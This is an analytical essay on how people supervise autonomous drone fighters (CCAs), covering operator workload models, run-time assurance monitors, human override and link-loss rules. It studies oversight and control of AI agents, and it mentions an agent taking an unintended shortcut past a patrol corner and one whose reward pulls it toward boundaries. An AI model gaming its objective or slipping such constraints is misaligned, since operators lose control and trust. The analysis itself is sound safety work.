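Singsit (2026) notes in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or the autonomy software. Without these details, outsiders cannot fully judge the result. The YFQ-44A has flown with both Hivemind and Lattice, so knowing the aircraft does not identify which agent took the orders. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, people from six Air Force organisations took part, including a software engineering group and the office that manages the F-22. The flight is good evidence that a CCA can receive an order from an F-22 and manoeuvre in response, but much weaker evidence that a pilot can do this repeatedly while fighting, with several aircraft and no team of specialists on call.

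### Cockpit or operations centre

All the tests in the table put the operator either near the drone or at a ground console. In a large air campaign, the operations centre that plans and coordinates all the flying in a region could direct CCAs instead. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the choice should depend on the mission. Three of the paper's four authors were serving colonels.

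The paper describes a trade-off between what it calls tactical responsiveness and operational effectiveness. A pilot on the scene can react quickly when something changes, while staff at a command centre can see more of the campaign and send aircraft where they are most needed. Pilots should therefore control missions that involve many surprises, and the command centre those that depend on coordination.

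Its example of a cockpit mission is a fighter sweep, a flight that goes looking for enemy aircraft. Two F-35s each have four CCAs, some with missiles and some with jamming equipment. The flight leader learns of more enemy fighters than she expected. She orders the CCAs to jam and harass them while the crewed jets pull back and reassess. There would be no time to ask a distant headquarters for a new plan. Engineers would have to prepare in advance a set of missions that she could assign quickly.

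The paper assigns control of interdiction (attacking supplies and transport behind the front) mostly to the command centre. In its example, an Army battery and a Navy destroyer fire Tomahawk missiles at one target, and the operations centre sends CCAs to protect the missiles on the way. No single pilot would be well placed to coordinate the timing. The paper also assigns defence against air attack to a central commander, on the ground or in a radar aircraft, because the job requires combining CCAs with ships and ground-based missiles.

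These categories have exceptions. Some interdiction flights search an area for mobile targets that planners cannot locate in advance. The paper returns control of these flights to the cockpit and gives a hypothetical example of one fighter with ten CCAs. In close air support, where aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, the soldier on the ground who already guides the strikes may be best placed to control the CCAs. The paper suggests that such soldiers could take them over directly.

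A central commander could also take CCAs away from a pilot. Suppose enemy fighters threaten a valuable radar aircraft hundreds of miles from the sweep. The operations centre could send the F-35s' CCAs to defend it, while the F-35s continue the sweep at greater risk. This may be the right decision for the campaign, but the flight leader now has to fight without the CCAs she had planned to use. If she and the centre can both send directives, the agent also needs a rule for whose orders to follow, and both of them need to know immediately when control has passed from one to the other.

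I think of the case for matching command to mission as plausible rather than proven.

The scenarios are fictional, and the paper calls for war games and exercises to test different arrangements. Its argument also has a difficulty, because it gives control to the cockpit in fast, confusing missions, when the pilot has the least attention to spare. CSIS recognises this and warns that unless agents can respond to changes themselves, pilots would have to handle more information than a human mind can process. The cockpit option therefore works only if each CCA needs very little of the pilot's time.

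Some aircraft could carry an operator who would be closer to the fight than a headquarters and would leave the flying to someone else. According to D'Urso, the Air Force is considering CCA control for the F-15E, whose second crew member could do the job of the battle manager in the L-39. Search also mentions operators on tankers.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Researchers who study how people supervise robots have a simple way to estimate fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University helped to develop it in the early 2000s. It needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. The estimate is

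$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{NT}{IT}+1$$

While one aircraft works alone, the operator can attend to others. The fraction is the number of others that fit into that time, and the 1 counts the aircraft working alone.

Suppose that each aircraft can patrol for 300 seconds without help and then needs 30 seconds of attention. In those 300 seconds the operator can attend to ten others, so the fan-out is 300/30 + 1 = 11. In a harder task, each aircraft might manage only 60 seconds alone and then need 120 seconds of attention, which gives a fan-out of 60/120 + 1 = 1.5. In practice the operator could supervise only one aircraft, because a second would need help a minute before the operator had finished with the first.

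Neglect time and interaction time depend on more than the aircraft. The same agent has a long neglect time on a quiet patrol and a short one near enemy missiles. Interaction time is longer when the display is hard to use or when the aircraft makes an odd turn that the operator has to figure out.

The formula also assumes that the operator never rests and that the aircraft need help in strict rotation, because 11 aircraft that each need 30 seconds in every 330 take up all of the operator's time. Real aircraft would need help at irregular times.

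A standard queueing model, which engineers use for one mechanic looking after several machines, shows the effect of irregular timing. If the averages stay at 300 and 30 seconds but the actual times vary at random, an operator with 11 aircraft has nothing to do for about a sixth of the time, because sometimes no aircraft needs help. At other times several need it together, and the average wait for the operator's attention is about 64 seconds, in which a jet at 900 km/h covers 16 km. With seven aircraft, the average wait falls to about 25 seconds.

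Even this model is too optimistic for combat, because it assumes that the aircraft need help independently. If a missile battery switches on its radar, all 11 may need new orders at once. At 30 seconds each, the last one waits five minutes for its turn, just when a delay is most dangerous.

Operators also lose time when they switch between aircraft, because they have to notice that one needs attention, remember what it was doing and work out what has changed. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds such waiting times to the interaction time. If they total 30 seconds in the patrol example, the fan-out drops from 11 to 300/60 + 1 = 6.

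### Experiments with operators

In their simulation, Cummings and Mitchell found that waiting times cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by up to 67%. The largest part came from operators losing track of the situation and not realising that an aircraft needed them. A highly automated arrangement, in which the software acts unless the operator objects, should leave few queues, but the predicted number still fell by 36%. More capable agents may therefore need fewer orders, but operators may still have to keep track of what each aircraft is doing.

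Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 42 US Navy personnel. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance starts to suffer when operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. If that limit holds for the patrol example, the number of aircraft one person can supervise falls from 11 to seven.

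These missiles needed only high-level replanning, so the result is relevant to agents that take directives. But a missile flies one way to a target and does not patrol or manoeuvre against fighters. The participants also sat at a two-screen workstation. A CCA operator with the same number of aircraft would probably have more to keep track of.

In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones while navigating, searching for targets and watching for system failures. Some pilots had an autopilot, some had audible alerts, and others had neither. Both the autopilot and the alerts improved performance by reducing interference between tasks. The autopilot also helped with the target search, which it did not perform, by freeing the pilots' attention.

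There is also evidence that one person can supervise much larger numbers. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied field exercises in which one commander directed more than 100 small drones and ground robots. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only briefly, and the commander still completed the missions. The commander could supervise so many robots because one order could direct a whole group. Small drones are also cheap and slow, so losing track of one matters far less than losing track of a combat jet.

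None of these experiments had the operator fly a fighter at the same time.

### What a fighter pilot could manage

When people ask Search how many drones he can fly at once, he says one if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. The fan-out formula gives much the same result. An aircraft flown by joystick has a neglect time of zero, which gives a fan-out of one. To supervise 100 aircraft that each need 30 seconds of attention, an operator would need each one to manage alone for about 50 minutes, which is believable on a quiet patrol but very optimistic on a contested one.

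His example of a fighter pilot is much less generous. A pilot flying at maximum speed to intercept an enemy may be able to give one order every five minutes. If the order takes 30 seconds, the pilot has a tenth of his time for supervision. The fan-out formula assumes that the operator does nothing else, so its result has to be multiplied by that share:

$$N=f\left(\frac{NT}{IT}+1\right)$$

Here N is the number of aircraft one person can supervise, and f is the share of that person's time available for them. For a fighter pilot with a tenth of their time available, on the patrol that allowed 11 aircraft, N is 0.1 × 11, or 1.1. The same agents doing the same task would therefore need ten times as many fighter pilots as dedicated operators to supervise them. This is a good reason to accept the claim in Search that a task becomes riskier when the operator has little time to give commands.

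The published plans assume more than one CCA per crewed fighter. Trevithick reports that proposed ratios range from three CCAs per fighter to eight, and that it is not clear how many the Air Force currently expects one person to manage. If a pilot spends a tenth of their time giving orders and each order takes 30 seconds, three aircraft would each have to work alone for about 15 minutes between orders. Eight would each have to do so for about 40 minutes, and a fight between aircraft can be over long before that.

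These ratios would be easier to reach if a pilot could give one directive to a whole group and let the agents divide the work, as the two L-29s did once they had their targets. Eight CCAs flying as two groups would need about as many orders as two aircraft. This helps only while the group stays together and a single order suits all of it. If one aircraft does something odd, the pilot has to supervise it individually. A two-seat fighter also has two people to share the work, so a ratio per fighter is not always a ratio per person.

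Shorter interactions would also help, but the tablets may demand too much of a pilot's attention. Michael Atwood of General Atomics, who has flown in a jet with one, said it was "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons, while also thinking about another aircraft. This is one person's experience, but his company sells these drones, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem. John Clark, then head of Skunk Works, told reporters that a touchscreen may be the fastest way to begin experiments but may not be the final answer. The Air Force still planned to begin adding tablet-based controls to its F-22s in the 2026 budget year, according to TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

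Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a simulation and training conference on 1 December 2026 that operators in general already faced a "massive cognitive load" that was overwhelming their ability to do everything asked of them in real time. On CCAs, he said the service risked "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything.

Cropsey gave no measurements. His warning concerns the information sent to the pilot rather than the number of orders the pilot gives. A CCA sends back its own status and what its sensors detect. The pilot has to take in some of this before deciding anything, so each new aircraft can lengthen the interactions with all the others. Even an agent that needed no orders could still take up a pilot's attention in this way.

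He compared the solution to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. But phone users rarely need to know why the software did something, while a pilot who sees a CCA turn towards their own aircraft may need the data that a simple display has hidden. He also wants the service to make its mistakes in simulators before it puts people at risk. Simulators would also be a good place to measure neglect and interaction times with real fighter pilots.

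## Fixed limits, override and loss of contact

A fighter pilot who can look at a CCA only once every few minutes will miss most of what it does. The pilot can accept this more easily if the aircraft's own computer keeps it above the terrain, inside its area and clear of other aircraft. An unexpected turn may still be a bad one, but it will not end in a crash or a border crossing, so the pilot can let it continue and judge the result.

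According to Search, aircrews have traditionally handled surprises partly by "honoring prioritized limits". In a crewed jet, the pilot knows the limits and observes them. With an agent, people have to decide in advance which limits software will enforce, and find a way to enforce them when they cannot predict the agent's next move.

### How run-time assurance works

Engineers cannot test a complex agent in every situation it might meet. With run-time assurance, they accept this and place a much simpler program, which they can verify, between the agent and the controls. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a cycle that the aircraft repeats throughout the flight:

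1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as a steep left turn.
2. A monitor takes the aircraft's position, speed and heading and predicts whether the action would lead to a broken limit.
3. If it would not, the action passes through unaltered.
4. If it would, a verified backup controller takes over and flies a simple escape manoeuvre.
5. Once the danger has passed, the backup hands control back.

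The prediction is the hard part, because an aircraft can be within its limits and already certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the leader. At 31 metres and closing fast, the wingman has broken no rule, but can no longer turn, climb or descend in time. The monitor therefore has to act while an escape still exists. If A is the set of all situations that respect the limits, the safe set S is smaller:

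$$S=\{x\in A:\ \text{the backup, starting from } x,\ \text{keeps the aircraft in } A \text{ from then on}\}$$

Here x stands for the aircraft's position, speed and heading. An aeroplane has to keep moving, so its backup cannot brake to a halt and stay there as a car's can. Its escape can instead end in a loiter circle, which it can repeat until someone gives it a new order or it runs low on fuel. The monitor then only has to check that the route to the circle is clear.

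Designers also have to choose when the backup returns control to the agent. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the agent may immediately head for the same limit again, and the aircraft will jerk back and forth between the two controllers. A "latched" system avoids this by keeping control until a separate condition is met, such as a clear course ahead or a human's approval.

The monitor checks only what the agent proposes, regardless of how the agent produced it, so engineers can replace the agent without verifying the monitor again. This would suit the CCA, whose flight software stays with the airframe while the Air Force changes the mission software. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement already used in the Boeing 777 airliner, which runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the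 simpler design's range of flight.

*Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for Air Force testers, calls the result a "sandbox" in which unverified software can operate. It claims that a certified monitor balances freedom and safety "perfectly". This is too strong, because the handbook also says the line between safe and unsafe is often blurry and hard to fix in advance.

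Switching to the backup can also end the flight. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a six-rotor drone whose backup cuts the thrust and opens a parachute. If the monitor switches too late, the drone may already be out of control, but switching too early ends a flight that was going well.

### The F-16's ground collision system

The Air Force has used run-time assurance on the F-16 since 2014, with a human pilot as the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it began to recover, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. The system takes over as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile, according to Edwards Air Force Base. It rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the jet is certain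 to clear the ground.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed "two recover" at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and a third time at 9,000. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

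The instructor was watching, understood the problem and reacted quickly, but he could only use the radio. An override might have saved the student too, if the instructor had used it at the first radio call. But the jet was losing more than 900 feet a second, so it would have fallen more than 9,000 feet further if he had taken ten seconds to react.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and the head of the company's Israeli division repeated these figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The laboratory does not date its count, which may be older. Either figure is strong evidence that a machine can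 enforce this limit in service. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. A system that pulled up without good reason would have been dangerous in low-level flying, and pilots would have switched it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make them do so.

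In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out how late the system could start a recovery. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident, and the pilot can interrupt it at any time.

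Automatic collision avoidance could be harder with an agent in control than with a pilot. Pilots try not to hit the ground, so they rarely need the system, but an agent whose reward draws it towards a boundary might trigger its monitor many times in one patrol. Other aircraft are also harder to avoid than terrain because they move. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has one escape manoeuvre, but Hobbs and colleagues report that its counterpart for mid-air collisions considers nine. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined system that protects against both kinds of collision.

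### How far from the boundary to turn

The edge of a patrol area shows how much room a limit needs. An aircraft flying level in a banked turn follows a circle of radius

$$r=\frac{v^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

where v is its speed, φ its bank angle and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 250 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is 62,500 / (9.81 × 1.73), or about 3.7 km. If the aircraft flies straight at a boundary, it travels one full radius towards it before it is flying parallel. It must therefore begin the turn at least 3.7 km away. The square makes speed expensive: at 350 metres a second, the same bank needs 7.2 km.

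A two-second delay on the link adds 0.5 km to this distance, and a person who takes ten seconds to notice the problem and react adds another 2.5 km. The last column of the table shows how much of the 40 km square patrol area, before any corner closes, is far enough from every edge for the aircraft to fly in any direction.

| What enforces the boundary | Delay | Distance needed head-on | Usable share of the area |
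|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on the aircraft | Almost none | 3.7 km | 67% |
| Monitor on the ground, over the link | 2 seconds | 4.2 km | 63% |
| Person, over the link | 12 seconds | 6.7 km | 44% |

A corridor 10 km wide would be too narrow for a person to keep the aircraft inside it, but a monitor on board would leave the aircraft a strip about 2.6 km wide in the middle to fly in.

The delay matters even more at a shallow angle. An aircraft approaching the boundary at 30 degrees needs only about 0.5 km to turn parallel to it, but gets 1.5 km closer during a 12-second delay. A person would therefore need four times as much room as an onboard monitor.

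These figures apply only if the operator is watching. A fighter pilot who can give one order every five minutes could look away from an aircraft just before it heads for the boundary. By the next order, the aircraft could have flown 75 km, almost twice the width of the area.

An onboard system has to enforce limits that the aircraft can break within seconds, such as those on terrain, collisions and nearby boundaries. An operator can enforce limits that take minutes to reach, for example by deciding when to end a patrol or by sending an aircraft home before its fuel runs low. But if one of these slower limits has to hold when the link fails, an onboard system must be able to enforce it too, because the operator can no longer order the aircraft home before it runs out of fuel.

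### Human override

An override lets a person replace the agent's action with another. When Search flew the YFQ-42A, his job was to take over if necessary, and an expert on the software was always on call. The aircraft once made an inappropriate turn, and he commanded it to fly a pre-planned heading. He chose that heading because another unexpected turn could have caused a mid-air collision.

A jet cannot stop in the air, so every override has to include something for it to do next. A fixed heading is easy to predict, but at 250 metres a second it takes the aircraft across a 40 km area in 160 seconds. A loiter circle keeps the aircraft in one place, where an enemy can find it. Steering by joystick makes the aircraft do what the operator wants, but takes up all of the operator's attention. The operator has to know which of these will happen before pressing the override button.

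More people might want to be able to override the aircraft in service than in a flight test. A fighter pilot may see a collision coming, while staff at a command centre may know that the area has just closed. One workable rule would let any of them send the aircraft into a loiter circle, but allow only the operator in charge to give it a new task. The aircraft would then never have to choose between conflicting orders, although someone with an incomplete picture could still interrupt a useful mission.

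Software can also take over from people. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026), participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter with no help, with a simple autopilot, or with an AI that offered to take over altitude and heading. They could accept or refuse the offer. Their average performance score rose from 64% without help to 81% with the autopilot and 89% with the AI, and they reported a lower workload.

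The participants flew the three versions in that order and then repeated them, always with the same mission scenario, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The wider design would also let the AI take control without asking when a person has too little time to decide. The reported results do not cover that option, which is the one most like Auto GCAS.

A late override can be more dangerous than none. Suppose an agent is flying straight at a boundary 4 km away and begins a 60-degree banked turn to stay inside. If nobody interferes, it will end up parallel to the boundary and about 300 metres inside it. The operator does not recognise the turn and orders the aircraft to level its wings. After ten seconds of reaction time and a two-second delay, the order takes effect 12 seconds into the turn, while the aircraft is still heading towards the boundary.

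By then the aircraft has turned about halfway and is 1.3 km from the boundary, which it will cross in about eight seconds with its wings level. To stay inside, it would have to resume the turn within two seconds. The link delay is also two seconds, so even an operator who saw the mistake instantly would be too late. The operator's attempt to correct the agent's sound turn caused the breach.

The same thing can happen in any escape manoeuvre, because the first half often makes sense only if the second half follows. One remedy is to also pass the operator's commands through the monitor, so that it blocks an override that would break a limit. Livermore and Leonard note that a monitor can verify commands from the ground, which also gives some protection against false commands from an attacker.

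A human who cannot override a fixed limit no longer has the final say. The F-16's designers let the pilot interrupt an automatic recovery, which makes sense because the pilot can see outside. The case for allowing this is weaker for the operator of a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) with a delayed picture on a tablet. Whether that operator should still override the agent is a separate question, and depends on whether they can tell an unexpected but sound action from a fault.

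### When the link fails

If the aircraft loses contact, nobody can override it. According to Search, traditional aircraft then follow a fixed set of pre-approved actions, so people know in advance what they will do. For example, a remotely piloted aircraft might climb, circle a preset point while it tries to reconnect, then fly home along a preset route. An agent could instead continue its mission.

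The best argument for the fixed routine is that other people can plan around it. Friendly pilots can avoid the return route, and staff on the ground know where to look for the aircraft. At 250 metres a second, an agent that keeps working could be anywhere within 75 km of its last known position five minutes after losing contact. It also keeps following its last order, even if the operator has since tried to cancel that order. If friendly aircraft have moved into its patrol area, it may have no way to detect this.

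An enemy can exploit the same predictability. If every CCA returns to base when it loses contact, an enemy can force them all out of the fight by jamming alone. An enemy who learns the preset route can also wait beside it, and a route that was safe at takeoff may later lead past a new missile battery. An agent could fly around the battery, and it could keep protecting a fighter whose pilot cannot contact it. These abilities are most valuable against an enemy who can jam radios, but an air force that has paid for them cannot use them there if it always turns them off when the link fails.

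Neither argument is decisive for every mission. On a peacetime training flight, abandoning a patrol does little harm and a collision would be a disaster, so the fixed routine is clearly better. In a war with constant jamming, the aircraft might be of little use unless it can work alone. Even then, it is much easier to accept an agent that keeps patrolling an area that friendly aircraft have orders to avoid than one that follows enemy aircraft wherever they go.

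A compromise is to give each directive an expiry time. The agent could finish its current patrol, take on nothing new, and start the fixed routine after, for example, 20 minutes without contact. Friendly pilots would then know how long to stay away. The operator would have to choose the time before losing contact, when it is hard to know how long the jamming will last.

The aircraft also needs to distinguish a broken link from a busy operator, because the two call for different responses. A fighter pilot who is silent for five minutes may be satisfied with the patrol. If the radios exchange automatic signals, the aircraft can detect that the link still works and stay where it is.

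If the link keeps dropping in and out, the aircraft could turn for home and back again every few seconds, a problem like the one between agent and backup. Waiting a fixed time before starting the routine would prevent most of this. After reconnecting, the aircraft could also continue the routine until the operator confirms a task, because its old orders may no longer make sense.

### What limits cannot exclude

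A monitor prevents only the harms somebody has specified. No limit would have stopped the agent's shortcut past the closed corner, because nobody had written one about coverage. A monitor could keep an aircraft safe even while the aircraft patrolled the wrong area.

The monitor also depends on accurate information. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a failed navigation system could lead Auto GCAS to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system checks its inputs and does not act if a supporting system has failed. A monitor that enforces a patrol boundary is most vulnerable to position errors. If a false satellite signal shifts the aircraft's estimated position by 5 km, the monitor will enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

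Two limits can also conflict. Suppose a CCA is flying beside the border of a neutral country that it must not enter, and a crewed fighter appears on a collision course. If the CCA can avoid the fighter only by crossing the border, it must break one of its limits. People have to rank the limits beforehand because there will be no time to consult an operator.

The F-16's ranking will not always suit an uncrewed jet. Hitting the ground is usually the worst outcome for a pilot, but a commander might prefer to lose a CCA over empty desert than let it hit the fighter or come down in a neutral country. Such rules accumulate quickly. The simulated mission in Paul and colleagues had no-fly zones over cities, height limits of 3,500 and 7,000 feet, enemy missile ranges and a neutral border, and each new rule can conflict with the existing ones.

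An air force could respond to these gaps with more limits and wider margins, but each one takes away some of the freedom it bought the agent for. A monitor that enforced the 500-foot training rule would have blocked the close head-on attacks that won the AlphaDogfight Trials. Blocking them would be right in an exercise, but in combat it could protect enemy aircraft from attack.

Limits may therefore have to change with the mission. The F-16 is a modest precedent because its pilots can choose between a normal setting and one with smaller safety margins for low flying. If CCA operators had a similar choice, they would need to know which setting was active, because an operator who wrongly thinks the normal setting is on may not intervene in a dangerous manoeuvre.

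## Telling a good unexpected action from a fault

Fixed limits can stop an agent from hitting the ground or leaving its area, but most unexpected maneuvers would do neither, so the operator still has to decide whether to let them continue. The present practice is to treat an unexpected maneuver as a malfunction and correct it.

### Why crews assume a malfunction

Airlines teach a version of this rule. Airbus' *Operations Golden Rules*, a January 2004 briefing note, words it as "When things don't go as expected, Take over". If the aircraft leaves the path the crew selected and they have no time to work out why, they switch to a simpler level of automation. If the flight computer was following a stored route, they dial in a heading and altitude. If the aircraft was already following dialled-in values, they fly by hand. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, repeats the rule in its lessons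 from a helicopter flight on which the autopilot changed modes by itself as the airspeed fell to zero.

The rule makes sense for these machines because the crew chose the path, so a departure from it is strong evidence that something is wrong, and because the simpler mode is easier to predict. The Flight Safety Foundation also warns that crews may spend too long trying to understand an alarm and neglect more urgent tasks. Airbus cites figures from the late 1990s in which slow or delayed crew action contributed to 45% of approach-and-landing accidents. But a missing or inappropriate action contributed to 72%, so acting quickly helps only if the action is right.

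The airline rule is less absolute than it sounds. Airbus tells crews that, when there is time, they should understand the situation before they act, and gain more time if they can, for example by entering a holding pattern.

Test crews stop more readily. U.S. Air Force rules for Edwards Air Force Base require crews' cards to list the tolerances at which the crew will abandon a manoeuvre. In the USAF Test Pilot School's *Flight Test Brevity Codes*, the call "terminate" means stop and take corrective action, and the caller gives the reason only after everyone has acknowledged. Slides from MIT (2024) describe similar precautions for trained agents on an uncrewed aircraft. The remote pilot could disable the agent at any time, and had to if it exceeded any limit.

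A U.S. Air Force instruction on test safety from November 2022 lists an "unfavorable departure" from the simulation among the unexpected events that affect safety. A favourable departure would not count, but someone has to decide which kind it is during the manoeuvre.

### Search's test flight

Search says his instinct as a test pilot is to stop when a machine surprises him. He acted on it in autumn 2025, when he overrode the agent's inappropriate turn with a pre-planned heading. Search thinks a person with common sense and training could easily have held height and speed inside the map area, as could an autopilot with coded rules. But the team could not rule out an unexpected decision by the agent.

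He does not say which way the aircraft turned, whether it was about to leave the area, or what caused the turn. The override also ended the turn before anyone could see where the aircraft would go. Overriding was very probably the right decision, because cancelling a turn on a test flight loses a few minutes, while a collision could kill someone.

But the episode does little to support his larger claim that an unexpected action can be correct. His essay reports no flight in which an unexpected action was correct, and in its only live example he had good reason to stop the action.

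### Surprises that proved correct

There is no public account of whether the unfamiliar missile evasions on the X-62A worked, so they do not fill this gap. The clearest confirmed cases come from a civil project called Loon, which provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. With no engine to push it along, a Loon balloon pumped air in to sink or out to rise until it found a wind blowing in a useful direction.

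When people directed the balloons, they usually chose nearly straight routes. The navigation software sometimes sent a balloon on a zig-zag that almost reversed its course. *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight* (Candido, 2019) reports that the staff were so surprised the first time that they overrode it. Even Candido, who had created the system, had to stare at the route for a while to understand it. The first balloon they allowed to finish the manoeuvre set a flight-time record from Puerto Rico to Peru.

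In late 2017 he noticed that four balloons that were supposed to be providing emergency service in Puerto Rico after a hurricane were circling over empty ocean to the south. He suspected a configuration error but could not find one. He then studied the forecasts and saw that the wind was about to change. The balloons stayed there until it did, then drifted straight back and arrived sooner than they would have on the usual loop through South America.

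These cases show that software can be right when its own designer thinks it is wrong, but not how often, because Candido describes successes and does not count the odd manoeuvres that were faults. He also had hours or days to investigate, and nobody was flying beside the balloons. Software can surprise its designer in this way without being a trained policy. These cases came before Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* announced a controller that learned by trial and error.

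The staff could not learn that the zig-zag manoeuvre was faster while they kept cancelling it. An air force that trained its operators to stop every unexpected action would likewise collect very little evidence about whether those actions were any good.

### The odds that a surprise is a fault

Whether to override depends on how likely a fault is and on what each possible mistake would cost. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the likelihood. Let F mean that the agent is faulty during one segment of a task, and S that it surprises the operator:

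$$P(F\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(S\mid F)\,P(F)+P(S\mid \text{not }F)\,P(\text{not }F)}$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of a fault given a surprise.

Suppose, for illustration, that faults occur in 1% of segments, and that a faulty agent surprises the operator 90% of the time and a sound agent 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 segments, 100 are faulty and produce 90 surprises. The other 9,900 are sound and produce 495. Only 90 of the 585 surprises, or about 15%, come from faults, because sound segments are so much more common than faulty ones.

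Now let R be the cost of letting a fault run, and C the cost of cancelling a sound action. If an override prevents all the harm from a fault, it is the better choice on average when

$$\frac{R}{C}>\frac{1-P(F\mid S)}{P(F\mid S)}=\frac{495}{90}=5.5$$

Suppose a CCA flying beside a crewed fighter turns towards it. Allowing a faulty turn may kill the fighter's pilot, while cancelling a sound one leaves the CCA in a slightly worse position. The first harm is far more than 5.5 times as great as the second, so the operator should override the turn even though it is probably sound.

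Suppose instead that a CCA chasing an enemy aircraft turns away from it, with no friendly aircraft nearby. The agent may have lost the target, or it may be taking a route that will cut the target off. The interception fails if the operator either lets a fault continue or cancels a sound manoeuvre. Both mistakes do equal harm, and the turn is more likely to be sound than faulty, so the operator should let it continue. Over 100 such surprises, an operator who always overrode the agent would lose about 85 interceptions, and one who never did would lose about 15.

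Many turns carry both risks. If a faulty turn in the chase also had a 1% chance of hitting a crewed jet, overriding would be right only if a collision were worse than 450 lost interceptions. In an exercise, any commander would say it was. The answer is less obvious in a war if the enemy aircraft are on their way to bomb an airbase.

The same formula gives the rule for older automation. A working autopilot rarely surprises its crew, so when an autopilot does surprise them, something is probably wrong. In the table, only how often a working system surprises its operator changes, and the other illustrative numbers stay the same.

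| A sound system causes surprise in | Chance that a surprise is a fault | Override if R is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of segments | 90% | 0.11 × C |
| 1% | 48% | 1.1 × C |
| 5% | 15% | 5.5 × C |
| 20% | 4% | 22 × C |

For crews, assuming a malfunction is a sensible rule in the first row's case but a poor one in the last two, unless the possible harm is severe.

The operator can also judge a surprise on its merits by looking for more evidence. Suppose the display shows a failed sensor in 60% of the surprises that are faults and 3% of those that are not. That would be 54 of the 90 faults and about 15 of the 495 sound actions, so seeing a failed sensor raises the chance of a fault from 15% to 78%. If the display shows no failed sensor, the chance falls to 7%. One quick check could therefore change the right decision, if the operator knows what to check.

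The fault rate is the least certain number in the calculation. According to the Air Force's instruction on test safety, it is difficult to compute failure probabilities with confidence for new and complex systems. Using the formula in practice would require measuring how reliable the agent is at each task.

### Trusting too much and too little

An operator can err by letting a faulty agent continue or by overruling a sound one. Researchers call a tendency toward the first error overreliance and a tendency toward the second disuse. Accident investigators will learn of many errors of the first kind, but an error of the second kind may leave them nothing to investigate, because nobody sees what the cancelled action would have achieved.

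Overreliance is easy to produce in a laboratory. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had a very reliable computer that prompted them when something needed attention, but it missed a few events. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97% of the events it missed, and students with it to only 59%, although both groups had working instruments.

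Professional pilots can also trust a false warning over their other instruments. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire. The other instruments showed a healthy engine, but every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered at least one further sign of fire that had never appeared.

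In this second experiment, the pilots trusted the warning system and so shut down a machine that was working properly. A fault light for a CCA could cause a similar error. If it wrongly labelled a turn as a fault, an operator who relied on it too heavily could overrule a sound agent.

People often stop relying on automation after they see it make a mistake. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had students search photographs of an Army base for a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after they saw it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. An operator who has had to correct one bad turn by an aircraft may likewise cancel its next several turns, even when they are good.

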